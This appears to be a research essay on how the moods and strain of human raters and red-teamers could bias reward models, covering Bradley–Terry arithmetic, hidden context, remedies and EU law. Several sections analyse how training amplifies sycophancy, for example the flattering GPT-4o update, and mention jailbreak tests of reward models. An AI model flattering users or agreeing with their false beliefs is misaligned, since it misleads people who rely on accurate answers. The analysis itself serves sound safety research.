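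The annotators agreed less about compassion and reasoning in batches with many toxic comments. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than distress. Those batches contained hardly any compassionate or well-reasoned comments, so annotators looked for slight signs of these qualities and disagreed about what they found. The effect of distress is hard to isolate in any comparison of upsetting and pleasant batches, because the material affects both the annotators' feelings and the difficulty of the task.

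### The strain of red-teaming

Red-teamers help create the disturbing material they judge, and those who do the job better have to read worse material. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how a tester may play a harasser or a sex trafficker, invent a plan such a person might use, and then assess how harmful the model's response is. Testers sometimes have to research extremist groups or child exploitation first.

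The work can also conflict with testers' morals. Gillespie and colleagues discuss moral injury, the distress of having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own values. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call the cycle of role-play, provocation and documentation "interactional labor". They compare it with acting, since actors who repeatedly play patients for medical students have developed some of their characters' symptoms. Some actors use "de-roling" exercises to help them step out of character.

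Knowing that the other party is a machine may not fully protect a tester from stress. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The participants knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress. The reaction was weaker when they communicated with her only by text, which is closer to most chatbot red-teaming.

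Evidence from red-teamers themselves is limited. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews and press accounts in which testers reported guilt, poor sleep, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. Some interviewees felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. But red-teamers in an early Anthropic project reported in well-being questionnaires that they felt positive about their tasks. These reports don't necessarily conflict, because testers work on different subjects and for different lengths of time. They also can't show how common serious strain is, because testers who suffered badly may be more eager to talk to a journalist, while confidentiality agreements and stigma may keep others quiet.

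Both papers also draw on research about content moderators, who remove violent, sexual or hateful posts from social media. In one survey that Pendse and colleagues cite, 93% of 188 moderators had moderate to severe distress, and those who saw disturbing content more often were more distressed. These findings are a good reason to take red-teamers' health seriously, but they are a poor guide to how many red-teamers are affected, because the two jobs differ. Moderators may view thousands of images and videos a day, many of real victims. A red-teamer might spend an afternoon trying to get a chatbot to write one racist joke, but has to come up with the offensive idea first.

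Gillespie and colleagues wrote an essay, and Pendse and colleagues argue for better workplace protection. Neither paper measures whether strained testers produce less accurate findings. Strain could make findings worse in several ways, some with more evidence than others.

Testers might miss faults because they give up sooner. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of exposing a particular fault in a model. A tester who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of exposing it, but one who stops after 50 has only a 64% chance. The closest evidence comes from Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, who found that toxic comments made annotators willing to work fewer hours. Those annotators were labeling existing text, though, and the researchers did not count missed faults.

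Testers might also become numb and stop recognizing harmful responses. If the tester makes all 100 attempts but recognizes only 70% of harmful responses, the chance of reporting the fault is about 76%. In this example, numbness lowers that chance less than giving up halfway does. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which content moderators became desensitized to distressing material, apparently as a way of coping. But a moderator can feel less upset by a post and still know that it breaks the rules. To find out whether numbness affects findings, researchers would have to check whether testers' severity ratings of the same responses fall over time.

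A change in beliefs could be harder to notice than numbness. According to Pendse and colleagues, some moderators have adopted fringe views after seeing them repeatedly. A red-teamer who came to find a conspiracy theory plausible might no longer count it as a failure when a model repeated it. Asking how she felt would not reveal this, because she might feel fine.

Strain could instead make testers report faults as more serious than they are. A tester who has spent the morning working with material about child abuse might find an ambiguous response in the afternoon more alarming than usual, or might find it trivial by comparison. Neither Gillespie and colleagues nor Pendse and colleagues report testing this, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Distress at the response itself can be useful, as it was when testers felt uneasy about the flattering version of GPT-4o.

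## How a rater's mood could pass into a trained model

Companies train reward models on labels from many raters, so some effects of a rater's mood cancel out, but others remain however many labels a company collects. Researchers have worked out mathematically when an effect could remain, but they have not yet measured one in a deployed model.

### Errors that average out

In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide errors of judgment into bias, which is the average error, and noise, which is how much the errors vary around that average. Kahneman gives the equation that connects them in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

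mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Occasion noise is one part of the noise. The rest comes from lasting differences between people, as when one rater is always stricter than another. The book tentatively estimates that these differences usually matter more.

Suppose 100 raters score an answer that deserves 6 out of 10. A good mood adds a point to a rater's score, and a bad mood takes one away. If half of the raters are in each mood, every score is wrong by a point, but the average is still 6. If all 100 are in a bad mood, the average is 5, and hiring another 900 raters in the same mood won't change that. Every score has a squared error of 1 in both cases, but the error is all noise in the first and all bias in the second.

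The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allow a rough estimate of occasion noise. If a rater has a usual favorite in each pair and picks it with probability *q* each time, she will make the same choice twice with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Raters repeated 68% of their choices, which corresponds to a *q* of 80%. About one label in five would then go against the rater's usual preference, whether because of mood or something else. This calculation ignores ties and treats all pairs as equally difficult.

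Even random departures of this kind narrow the measured preference when raters choose between two answers. If 70% of raters usually prefer answer A, and everyone goes against their usual preference a fifth of the time, A wins only 62% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Collecting more labels makes the 62% more precise but does not bring it back to 70%. The reward model still scores A higher, but by a smaller margin.

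Inconsistencies in real ratings may also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues examined two sets of human ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). In one, a person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful various prompts were, and the less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

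Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is more than random variation around a common average. The scale could explain part of their result, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They did not measure mood, so they could not tell whether it contributed to the inconsistency.

### From a mood to a reward score

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out what happens when raters' states push labels in one direction. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a score and predicts how often one answer will beat another from the difference between their scores:

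probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. To train a reward model, developers work backward from the raters' choices to the scores that best fit them.

In the usual version, each answer has one true score. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the score depend on the rater's state, so an answer can be worth more to a strained rater than to a rested one. The labels do not record that state, so the reward model fits a single score per answer to labels given in different states. The labels depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so a mood changes them only if it raises one answer's score more than the other's.

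In the landlord case, let *p* be the probability that an unstrained rater picks the warm but vague answer over the curt but correct one. Strain raises this probability by δ (delta), and a fraction *f* of the labels come from strained raters. The warm answer's overall share of the labels is then:

(1 − *f*) × *p* + *f* × (*p* + δ) = *p* + *f*δ

Suppose unstrained raters are evenly split, strained raters supply 20% of the labels, and strain adds 15 points to the warm answer's chances. The warm answer's share rises from 0.50 to 0.53, because 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03. To fit that share, the reward model has to score the warm answer higher by:

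ln(0.53 ÷ 0.47) ≈ 0.12

The final step of training can turn this small gap into a large change in behavior. This step penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, a reward gap multiplies the odds of the favored answer by e^(gap ÷ penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.1, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds by about 3.3, so a model that originally wrote the two answers equally often would write the warm one 77% of the time. With a penalty strength of 1, it would write the warm one only 53% of the time.

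The same step also magnifies real differences in quality, so mood matters most when two answers are nearly tied. Suppose unstrained raters pick the warm answer only 30% of the time, and strain raises the overall figure to 33%. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the trained model would write the warm answer only about 8 times in 10,000, up from 2. Strain could therefore change a model's tone, if raters have no strong preference about it, without making the model repeat mistakes that most raters notice.

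Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their values of *f* and δ only to illustrate the calculation, and neither value is known for the raters of any current model. Later rounds of training with other raters could also weaken or override the effect.

It is uncertain whether a bad mood makes raters favor warm answers or mark them down. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favor comforting answers, but in Crolic and colleagues' experiments, angry customers gave humanlike chatbots lower ratings. If 10% of labels came from sad raters who were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the warm answer, and another 10% came from angry raters who were 15 points less likely to choose it, the two effects would cancel out.

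### Raters who share a mood

Raters who work for the same contractor may have the same deadlines, pay and upsetting material, which could strain many of them at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways this could happen. Raters might carry strain over from another job, such as labeling violent text, in which case their labels should depend on their earlier assignments. Or the preference task itself might include prompts about abuse or suicide, and their labels should then shift during a session as distressing prompts build up.

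When people in a group tend to answer alike, each additional person provides less new information. The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect measures this loss. For groups of *n* people whose answers have a correlation of ρ (rho):

design effect = 1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters giving one label each provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters (1,000 ÷ 20.9). The correlation of 0.1 is also illustrative. A real correlation could also come from shared instructions or a shared culture, so it would not by itself be evidence of a shared mood.

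Correlation does not change the expected shift, which is still *f*δ, but it makes any one round of labeling less reliable. If raters are evenly split, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent labels. With the equivalent of only 48 independent labels, it is 7.2 points, so a three-point shift caused by strain would be almost impossible to detect.

A company trains on the labels it has, so it can't rely on good and bad weeks averaging out. Suppose strain affects 20% of labels over a year, but the company collects all its labels during a week when 80% of raters are strained. Strain would then move the warm answer's share in that dataset by 12 points instead of 3.

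Common quality checks could easily miss a shared mood. Raters who are all strained in the same way will tend to agree, so a company that checks for disagreement might flag the one rater who is not strained. The company could also test the reward model on labels held back from training. But if those labels come from the same raters in the same state, a reward model that has learned the effects of their mood will predict the labels better than one that has not.

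### Five predictions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that strained raters prefer answers that acknowledge a user's feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally, mirror them, and delay any advice. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity" and make five predictions about it.

| Prediction | Can outsiders test it? |
|---|---|
| The longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation | No, because it requires companies' records of individual raters |
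| Models show the pattern most when prompts involve trauma or loneliness, and least when prompts are neutral | Yes, on public models |
| Models trained with different raters under different conditions differ most on trauma and least on neutral prompts | Only if companies disclose the conditions |
| On distress prompts, affected models offer more validation relative to advice than models trained under ordinary conditions | Only if companies disclose the conditions |
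| When a message could call for either support or a safety refusal, such as one about suicidal thoughts, affected models lean toward support | Only if companies disclose the conditions |

The first prediction is the most informative because it is the only one directly about raters. A company could test it by following the same raters over time. The company would have to account for changes in their tasks, since raters who have seen more distressing material may also be working on different prompts.

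The second prediction is the easiest to test, but a positive result would be weak evidence of strain, because a calm rater would also want more comfort in an answer to a grieving person than in an answer about train times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their prediction with training that makes a model equally warmer on every subject, but sensible ratings are unlikely to have that effect. They accept that the pattern could come from other training data or from a company's instructions to the model. A company may also have made its model emotionally engaging on purpose.

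Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot study to check whether their measurements work. It would collect five answers to each of 200 prompts from three successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly available model. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the comparisons generated for that model's training, so the pilot would not directly test the effect of human strain. But they point out that an AI judge could pass on a pattern it had absorbed from its own training. A human mood could then influence models whose developers had used no human raters, and that influence would be very hard to trace.

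The hypothesis would be weaker if raters' preferences stayed stable over time once researchers had accounted for the prompts, the models and the instructions, because strain would then probably not be affecting those preferences much. It would also be weaker if raters' choices did not shift within a session.

Drift in ratings alone would not be strong evidence of a mood effect, because Arena's voters became steadily harsher without any sign that mood was responsible. Stronger evidence would be raters' preferences shifting after distressing prompts and returning to normal after a break.

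### Hidden moods and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) offers a more general theory. It defines "hidden context" as anything that affects the labels but is not in the reward model's input. Its main example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. The hidden context here is income, but a rater's mood would work the same way.

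Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can assign any scores.

Suppose raters in the landlord case compare three answers, and their order of preference depends on their mood.

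| Rater's mood | Share of labels | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60% | Curt but correct | Warm but vague | Sympathy only |
| Upset | 40% | Warm but vague | Sympathy only | Curt but correct |

The curt answer beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so its Borda count is 60%. The warm answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the curt one and all of its comparisons with the sympathetic one, so its Borda count is 70%. The sympathetic answer's count is 20%. The reward model therefore ranks the warm answer first, even though most labels come from calm raters and most raters prefer the curt answer to the warm one.

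Without the sympathetic answer, which nobody likes best, the reward model would rank the curt one first. A minority's mood could therefore decide which answer wins, depending on which other answers the company happened to include.

The labels don't show whether raters value the warm answer more on average, because they record which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. Suppose 60% of raters are calm and value the curt answer at 9 out of 10 and the warm one at 8, while upset raters value them at 1 and 6. The warm answer is then worth more on average, by 7.2 to 5.8. If calm raters instead value the curt and warm answers at 10 and 3, and upset raters at 4 and 6, the curt answer is worth more, by 7.6 to 4.2. Both cases can produce the same labels, because calm raters prefer the curt answer and upset raters prefer the warm one in each. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can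 always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many labels it has.

They also prove that if the hidden context only adds independent random noise of the same kind to every answer's value, the reward model will normally rank the answers by their average value. Irritation that makes a rater careless about all answers might add this kind of noise, but a mood that makes her prefer warm answers would not.

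Their experiment shows that hidden context can matter in real data. They used a dataset in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and they trained reward models without including which instruction applied. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of the jailbreaks. The rate was 52.4% with only the helpfulness labels and 25.1% with both. But these raters had conflicting instructions, which probably influence choices much more than moods do.

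### How training amplifies a bias

Researchers have studied the later steps of this process most closely for sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) examine when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. If training changes the model only slightly, agreement becomes more common when the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections. Under stronger training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can be enough to make agreement more common.

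The effect also depends on what the model did before training. Suppose the reward gap is again 0.12 and the penalty strength 0.1, with one score for all agreeing answers and another for all correcting answers. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 45% of the time afterward, but a model that started at 1% would reach only about 3%. A bias in the labels therefore does much less harm when the model is already confident of the facts.

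Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average scores back to raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers. The difference depends on the average of the log odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer. Log odds give lopsided results extra weight. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, 55% of raters choose the agreeing answer, and in the tenth only 1% do. The average is negative, so the reward model scores correction higher, even though raters lean toward agreement in most pairs. A few comforting answers that almost everyone rejects might likewise outweigh a mild preference for comfort.

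To see how often real reward models favor agreement, researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief or an unfounded challenge to the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for about 30–40% of the questions.

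They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the final one more likely to agree with the user on questions where the reward model favored agreement, and less likely on the other questions.

This is good evidence that a biased reward model changes behavior, but Shapira and colleagues did not test whether raters' feelings cause the bias. They suggest that a rater may prefer an answer that is "emotionally aligned" with the user, even without sharing the user's mistaken belief. Raters may also share that belief. They expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens when users click thumbs-up, but they have not tested this. If they are right, a user's feelings could matter more than a paid rater's, because the user is judging replies to her own views.

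### Thumbs-up clicks and GPT-4o

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the clearest public case of user approval distorting a model's training. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the resulting answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI was later more cautious about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. The company still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

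The user trial that led OpenAI to release the update relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. OpenAI says such trials compare models by what users click, which answers they prefer, and how they use the product. If people tend to approve of flattery, a trial that counts approval will make a flattering model look better. A company that tests a reward model on labels from the same strained raters has a similar problem.

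Mood may have played no part, since cheerful people can enjoy flattery too. The company could have tested this by comparing clicks from the same users on days when they sounded upset and days when they did not. The answers would have had to be equally flattering on both, because models answer upset users differently.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A passing mood should affect a user's opinion of a month of conversations less than it affects a single click. But loneliness that has lasted for years could still affect that opinion.

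### Whether a mood-free preference exists

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula compares strained raters with the same raters when unstrained. One could object that people are always in some mood, so there is no undistorted preference to use as a baseline. Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of research suggesting that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever is on their minds. On this view, a rater's bad mood helps form her opinion of the two answers rather than distorting one she already had.

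The formula still applies despite this objection because it only needs two conditions to compare. The baseline could be a rater's choices after a good night's sleep, or her average over a month, and δ would be the difference from that baseline. If δ isn't zero, a model trained on labels from one condition will differ from a model trained on labels from the other. Judging whether either set of labels is wrong requires a standard outside the labels.

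Tenancy law sets the notice period, so an answer that gives the wrong one is worse whatever mood the rater is in. There is no similar standard for how warm an answer should be. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise means unwanted variability, and that nobody would want all film reviewers to be identical. A company that wants its model to have a consistent tone may count raters' changing taste for warmth as noise, even if the raters are not making mistakes.

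If an answer is for someone who is upset, a rater who is also upset may judge its tone better than a calm one. A calm rater may underestimate how much comfort she would want on a bad day, just as the calm men in Ariely and Loewenstein's experiment failed to predict how they would answer when aroused.

A lonely user who prefers a comforting answer may be right about what she needs. If her father has just died and she writes that she can't sleep, sympathy may help her more than a list of tips. But if she asks about an eviction notice, a comforting answer that leaves out the deadline could lead to her losing her home. Ghafouri and colleagues raise a similar worry about a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting at the time rather than what helps them later. Asking the user a week later whether the answer helped would be a better test than a rating influenced by her mood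 at the time.

A lonely rater's preference for comfort becomes a problem when it influences answers to people who do not share it. If she mentions in her message that she is lonely, her loneliness is no longer hidden context, and the reward model can learn to favor comfort for users who say they are lonely. But if she asks an ordinary question about tax and gives a vague answer a thumbs-up because it was friendly, the data contain no sign of why she liked it. The reward model may then learn to favor friendly, vague answers for everyone who asks about tax.

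## Changes to rating and red-teaming procedures

Companies can try to weaken the effect of mood while people are rating, or organize the work so that the effect does less damage. Several of the proposals come from other professions or from experiments that did not involve AI, and some would have drawbacks for the workers.

### Asking raters how they feel

The simplest remedy is to ask raters, before they start, how they feel and why. Knowing the cause may stop them from counting an unrelated feeling against the answers, as a short message did for the angry students in Dunn and Schweitzer's film experiment. However, that message told the students where their anger might have come from. Raters in a vague bad mood may not know its cause, so the question might not help the raters who need it most.

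Asking raters about themselves can also change their judgments in unintended ways. In *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 104 people rated how harmful 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender were. Before rating, 60 of them talked to a chatbot about their own experience, and the chatbot turned the conversation into a short first-person account for them to keep. These 60 gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 among the others (*p* = 0.029), and agreed with one another less. They may have noticed more in the posts, or guessed that the researchers wanted them to find harm.

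That conversation was about life experience and was much longer than a question about mood, but it is still a good reason to test any new question before asking every rater. A company could ask a random half of its raters the question and compare how the two halves judge the same answers, including some with known errors.

### Watching how raters read

A company could instead look for signs of inattention in how raters read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to compare chatbot answers on a screen that blurred all the text except where they pointed the mouse. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

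| Reading behavior | Link with agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Returning to a section after leaving it | More common among raters who agreed |
| Going back and forth between the two answers | More common among raters who disagreed |
| Time per word | 315 milliseconds when raters agreed, 338 when they disagreed |
| Share of words read | No significant difference (58% and 57%) |

Raters often skipped the ends of answers, especially those they rejected, yet raters who read less did not disagree more. Flagging raters for skipping text would therefore be a poor way to find bad labels. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging unusually fast readers as possibly careless, but in their data the raters who disagreed were slightly slower on average. Slow reading and going back and forth may just be signs of a difficult pair of answers.

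The researchers did not measure mood or accuracy, and raters can agree on a wrong answer. Some pilot participants complained that the blurred text slowed them down, so the researchers recommend paying people more.

### Repeating items and spreading them out

A company can measure occasion noise by putting some comparisons back into the same rater's queue on another day without telling her. Repeats reveal which kinds of comparison people judge inconsistently, though they don't correct any labels. The company could then give those kinds of comparison less weight in training.

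Finding out whether mood causes the inconsistency takes far more data. Suppose raters who label the same item twice make the same choice 68% of the time (the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) if their mood is the same on both days, and 63% of the time if it has changed. Even if every repeat were independent, the company would need about 1,400 repeats with the same mood and 1,400 with a changed mood for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one label in 20 is a repeat, that means more than 55,000 labels.

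Repeated items are a poor way to judge individual raters. With 50 repeats, one rater's consistency score has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A rater could also get a perfect score by always choosing the longer answer.

Companies can also spread the work across shifts and vendors. If one team labels every prompt about grief in one bad week, the effect of its mood can't be separated from the effect of the subject. Assigning prompts to teams at random prevents this and takes little effort. When people in a group share a mood, dividing the labels among more groups preserves more information. If labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 labels from five groups of 200 carry about as much information as 48 independent labels, while 1,000 labels from 50 groups of 20 carry about as much as 345.

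Spreading the work across more raters doesn't help if they are all strained, because the strain still changes their labels by the same amount on average. To compare work shifts, a company needs raters on different shifts to label some of the same items. A shared sample is more practical than labeling everything twice, which would double the cost. Even then, a difference between vendors may come from how they train raters rather than from the raters' emotional states.

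### Distressing material and long sessions

Strain from labeling violent text could carry over into preference rating, so a company could stop assigning both jobs to the same people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public sources rarely reveal how many people do both, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference this would make.

Some preference prompts are about abuse or suicide. A company shouldn't drop them, because bad answers to them can do serious harm. It could put them in separate sessions and give raters a break before they return to ordinary prompts. But separate sessions might be harder on the raters, since the annotators in Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' project found a mixture of hostile and friendly comments easier to bear. Alternating distressing and ordinary sessions might be a reasonable compromise.

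Shorter sessions should help if tiredness or distress builds up as people work. Companies can already use timestamps to check whether labels change during a session, but raters who are coping well may choose to work longer, which would hide a decline. Companies could test this better by assigning session lengths at random and planting answers with known errors throughout. The drift that Abdulmumin and colleagues found occurred over weeks, so it doesn't help much in choosing between one-hour and three-hour sessions.

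A limit on hours can also reduce workers' pay, especially if they are paid by the item. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that fair pay, psychological support and limits on distressing content may improve the labels as well as the workers' well-being. If so, paying workers for breaks could also improve the data.

### Reward models that predict a range of scores

Developers can also change the reward model. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed models that predict a range of scores, to represent how much an answer's value depends on things missing from the data. One version predicts an average score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, for each answer:

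probability that A beats B = Φ((μ of A − μ of B) ÷ √(σ² of A + σ² of B))

The function Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. Training finds the averages and standard deviations that best fit the raters' choices.

In the landlord case, suppose the warm answer has an average score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, because its value to raters depends heavily on their mood. The curt answer has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The warm answer would win 54% of comparisons, and a developer who ranked answers by average score would favor it. A more cautious developer could rank them by the score each has a 99% chance of exceeding, which is −3.7 for the warm answer and −0.4 for the curt one. The curt answer would then rank first.

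Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the dataset that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the mixture. The method therefore detected that something was missing from the mixed data.

Cautious ranking also made the reward model less vulnerable to jailbreaks. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks. A model that predicts the probability of each of several possible scores did so for 32.1% without cautious ranking and 13.4% with it, so predicting a range of scores was not enough on its own. The model with cautious ranking was slightly less accurate at picking the more helpful answer, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

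This method needs no information about raters' moods, so it could be useful where recording them would be intrusive. But it can't distinguish a changing mood from a political disagreement, and the researchers did not test it on mood. It would also miss a mood that all raters shared, because their labels would agree and the predicted range would be narrow, even if the average was wrong.

### De-roling, rotation and second graders

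Pendse and colleagues base their proposals for red-teamers on the practices of actors, therapists, social workers, war photographers and content moderators. They did not test the proposals on red-teamers.

To de-role, actors can think of the character as a separate person and talk with others about how it felt to play the part, ideally in a different room. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers who work from home use a separate computer profile or chat application for testing. Some journalists who view violent footage have a similar ritual of imagining that they are putting on a raincoat or sitting behind bulletproof glass.

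De-roling exercises are meant to protect testers' health, but they might also improve testers' judgment if playing an extremist all morning changes what seems extreme. To test this, a company could have all its testers grade the same saved transcripts after a session, with a randomly chosen half doing the exercises before grading. The main cost would be testers' paid time. Confidentiality agreements might also restrict what testers can discuss, though Pendse and colleagues think these agreements may not cover feelings.

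Red-teamers could rotate between subjects such as fraud, extremism and self-harm. The idea comes from social work, where researchers have recommended giving each person a variety of cases to prevent compassion fatigue, a loss of sympathy caused by the job. However, a red-teamer who changes subject every week has less time to learn how extremists write, and so may find fewer faults. If red-teamers move from disturbing subjects to preference ranking, their strain could also affect the preference labels.

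Having a second person grade severity later, from the transcript, would reduce the influence of the tester's emotions on the grade. The tester may be numb, upset or proud of a successful attack, while the second grader has not spent the morning playing a role. In the earlier example, a numb tester who made 100 attempts to expose a fault had a 76% chance of reporting it. If a second grader read all 100 transcripts and recognized 90% of harmful responses, the chance of the fault being reported would rise to 84%.

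Having a second person grade the results can't make up for attempts that the tester never made. The second person also has to read the disturbing material, and may miss context that the tester understood. The company should keep both grades, since a tester's alarm may be justified, and should not delay urgent reports to wait for the second one.

Testers may also benefit from talking to one another. Pendse and colleagues cite a study in which content moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek professional help, so the result doesn't show that counseling fails. In other studies, some moderators avoided counselors because they feared their employer would learn what they said.

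### The case against recording mood

That fear is also a serious objection to asking raters about their moods. Contractors who depend on a company for next week's work may doubt that it is safe to report a bad mood. Many of those who do will report a good one instead, and the company will have invaded their privacy for data it can't trust. If a company did send work only to cheerful people, it would punish those who were honest about a bereavement or an illness.

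Mood records could also lead a company to discard good judgments. Suppose 100 people rate a cruel answer, and half feel integral disgust, meaning disgust caused by the answer itself. Of those 50, 90% reject the answer, compared with 60% of the others, so 75% reject it overall. If the company removes the labels of everyone who was upset, it loses the better judges, the rejection rate falls to 60%, and the cruel answer looks more acceptable.

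Asking about mood before the first item would reduce this problem, because the answers could not yet have affected the rater's mood. The company could use the records only to study groups of raters, never to remove a person's labels or decide who gets work. An independent researcher could hold the records so that managers never saw them. Some raters would still distrust the arrangement, so they should be free to skip the question without losing pay.

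### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

The EU's AI Act bans using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or characteristic movements.

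Self-report appears to fall outside the ban because when a rater selects her mood from a list, no AI system infers it and she provides no biometric data. The table shows how the Commission's interpretation applies to this and other ways of monitoring raters.

| Method | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| The rater selects her mood from a list | Apparently not |
| AI infers her mood from what she writes | No, because written text is not biometric data |
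| AI infers anger from her face or typing rhythm | Yes |
| AI infers boredom from her mouse movements | Probably |
| AI detects tiredness from her mouse movements | No, because fatigue is a physical state |

The second answer is open to challenge. The ban refers only to AI systems that infer emotions and does not mention biometric data. The Commission took the limit to biometric data from a definition elsewhere in the Act, and the Bundesnetzagentur notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. A court could therefore decide that the ban covers AI analysis of a rater's written comments. It would be harder to extend the ban to a simple form that involves no AI.

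The safety exception probably wouldn't cover a company that only wanted better labels. Systems that qualify for an exception must still follow the Act's rules for high-risk AI, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. The Act's *Recital 44*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also warns that emotion-recognition systems have limited reliability and that even the same person expresses emotions differently in different situations. An inaccurate mood detector would add errors to the data it was supposed to correct, which is another reason to avoid these systems.

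EU data protection law still covers mood records that fall outside the ban if they can be linked to a person. Proposed changes to the law may weaken that protection. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, November 2026) reported on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the changes would reduce employees' data rights.

### A decisive experiment

Researchers could test the effect of emotion on ratings without monitoring anyone at work. They would recruit experienced raters and randomly assign each to write about something that had made them angry, something that had made them sad, or an ordinary day. Because Leon and colleagues' writing exercise failed online, the researchers would first need to check that theirs works. They should do this with separate participants, since asking raters how they feel might remove the effect.

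Each rater would then compare 20 saved pairs of answers, one correct and one with a planted factual error. The task has to be short because anger fades quickly. The warmer answer would be correct in half of the pairs and wrong in the other half. H is the share of warmer answers chosen when they are correct, and F is the share chosen when they are wrong. Discernment is z(H) − z(F), and the lean toward warmth is ½[z(H) + z(F)]. The table shows a possible result.

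| Group | Warm answer chosen when correct | Warm answer chosen when wrong | Correct choices | Discernment | Lean toward warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 75% | 25% | 75% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Sad | 85% | 40% | 72.5% | 1.29 | 0.39 |

In this example, sadness hardly affects the raters' ability to find errors but gives them a clear preference for warmth, so counting only correct choices would miss most of the change. Comparisons also can't measure general leniency, so each rater would judge another 20 answers one at a time, half of them flawed, and the researchers would calculate sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) from those judgments.

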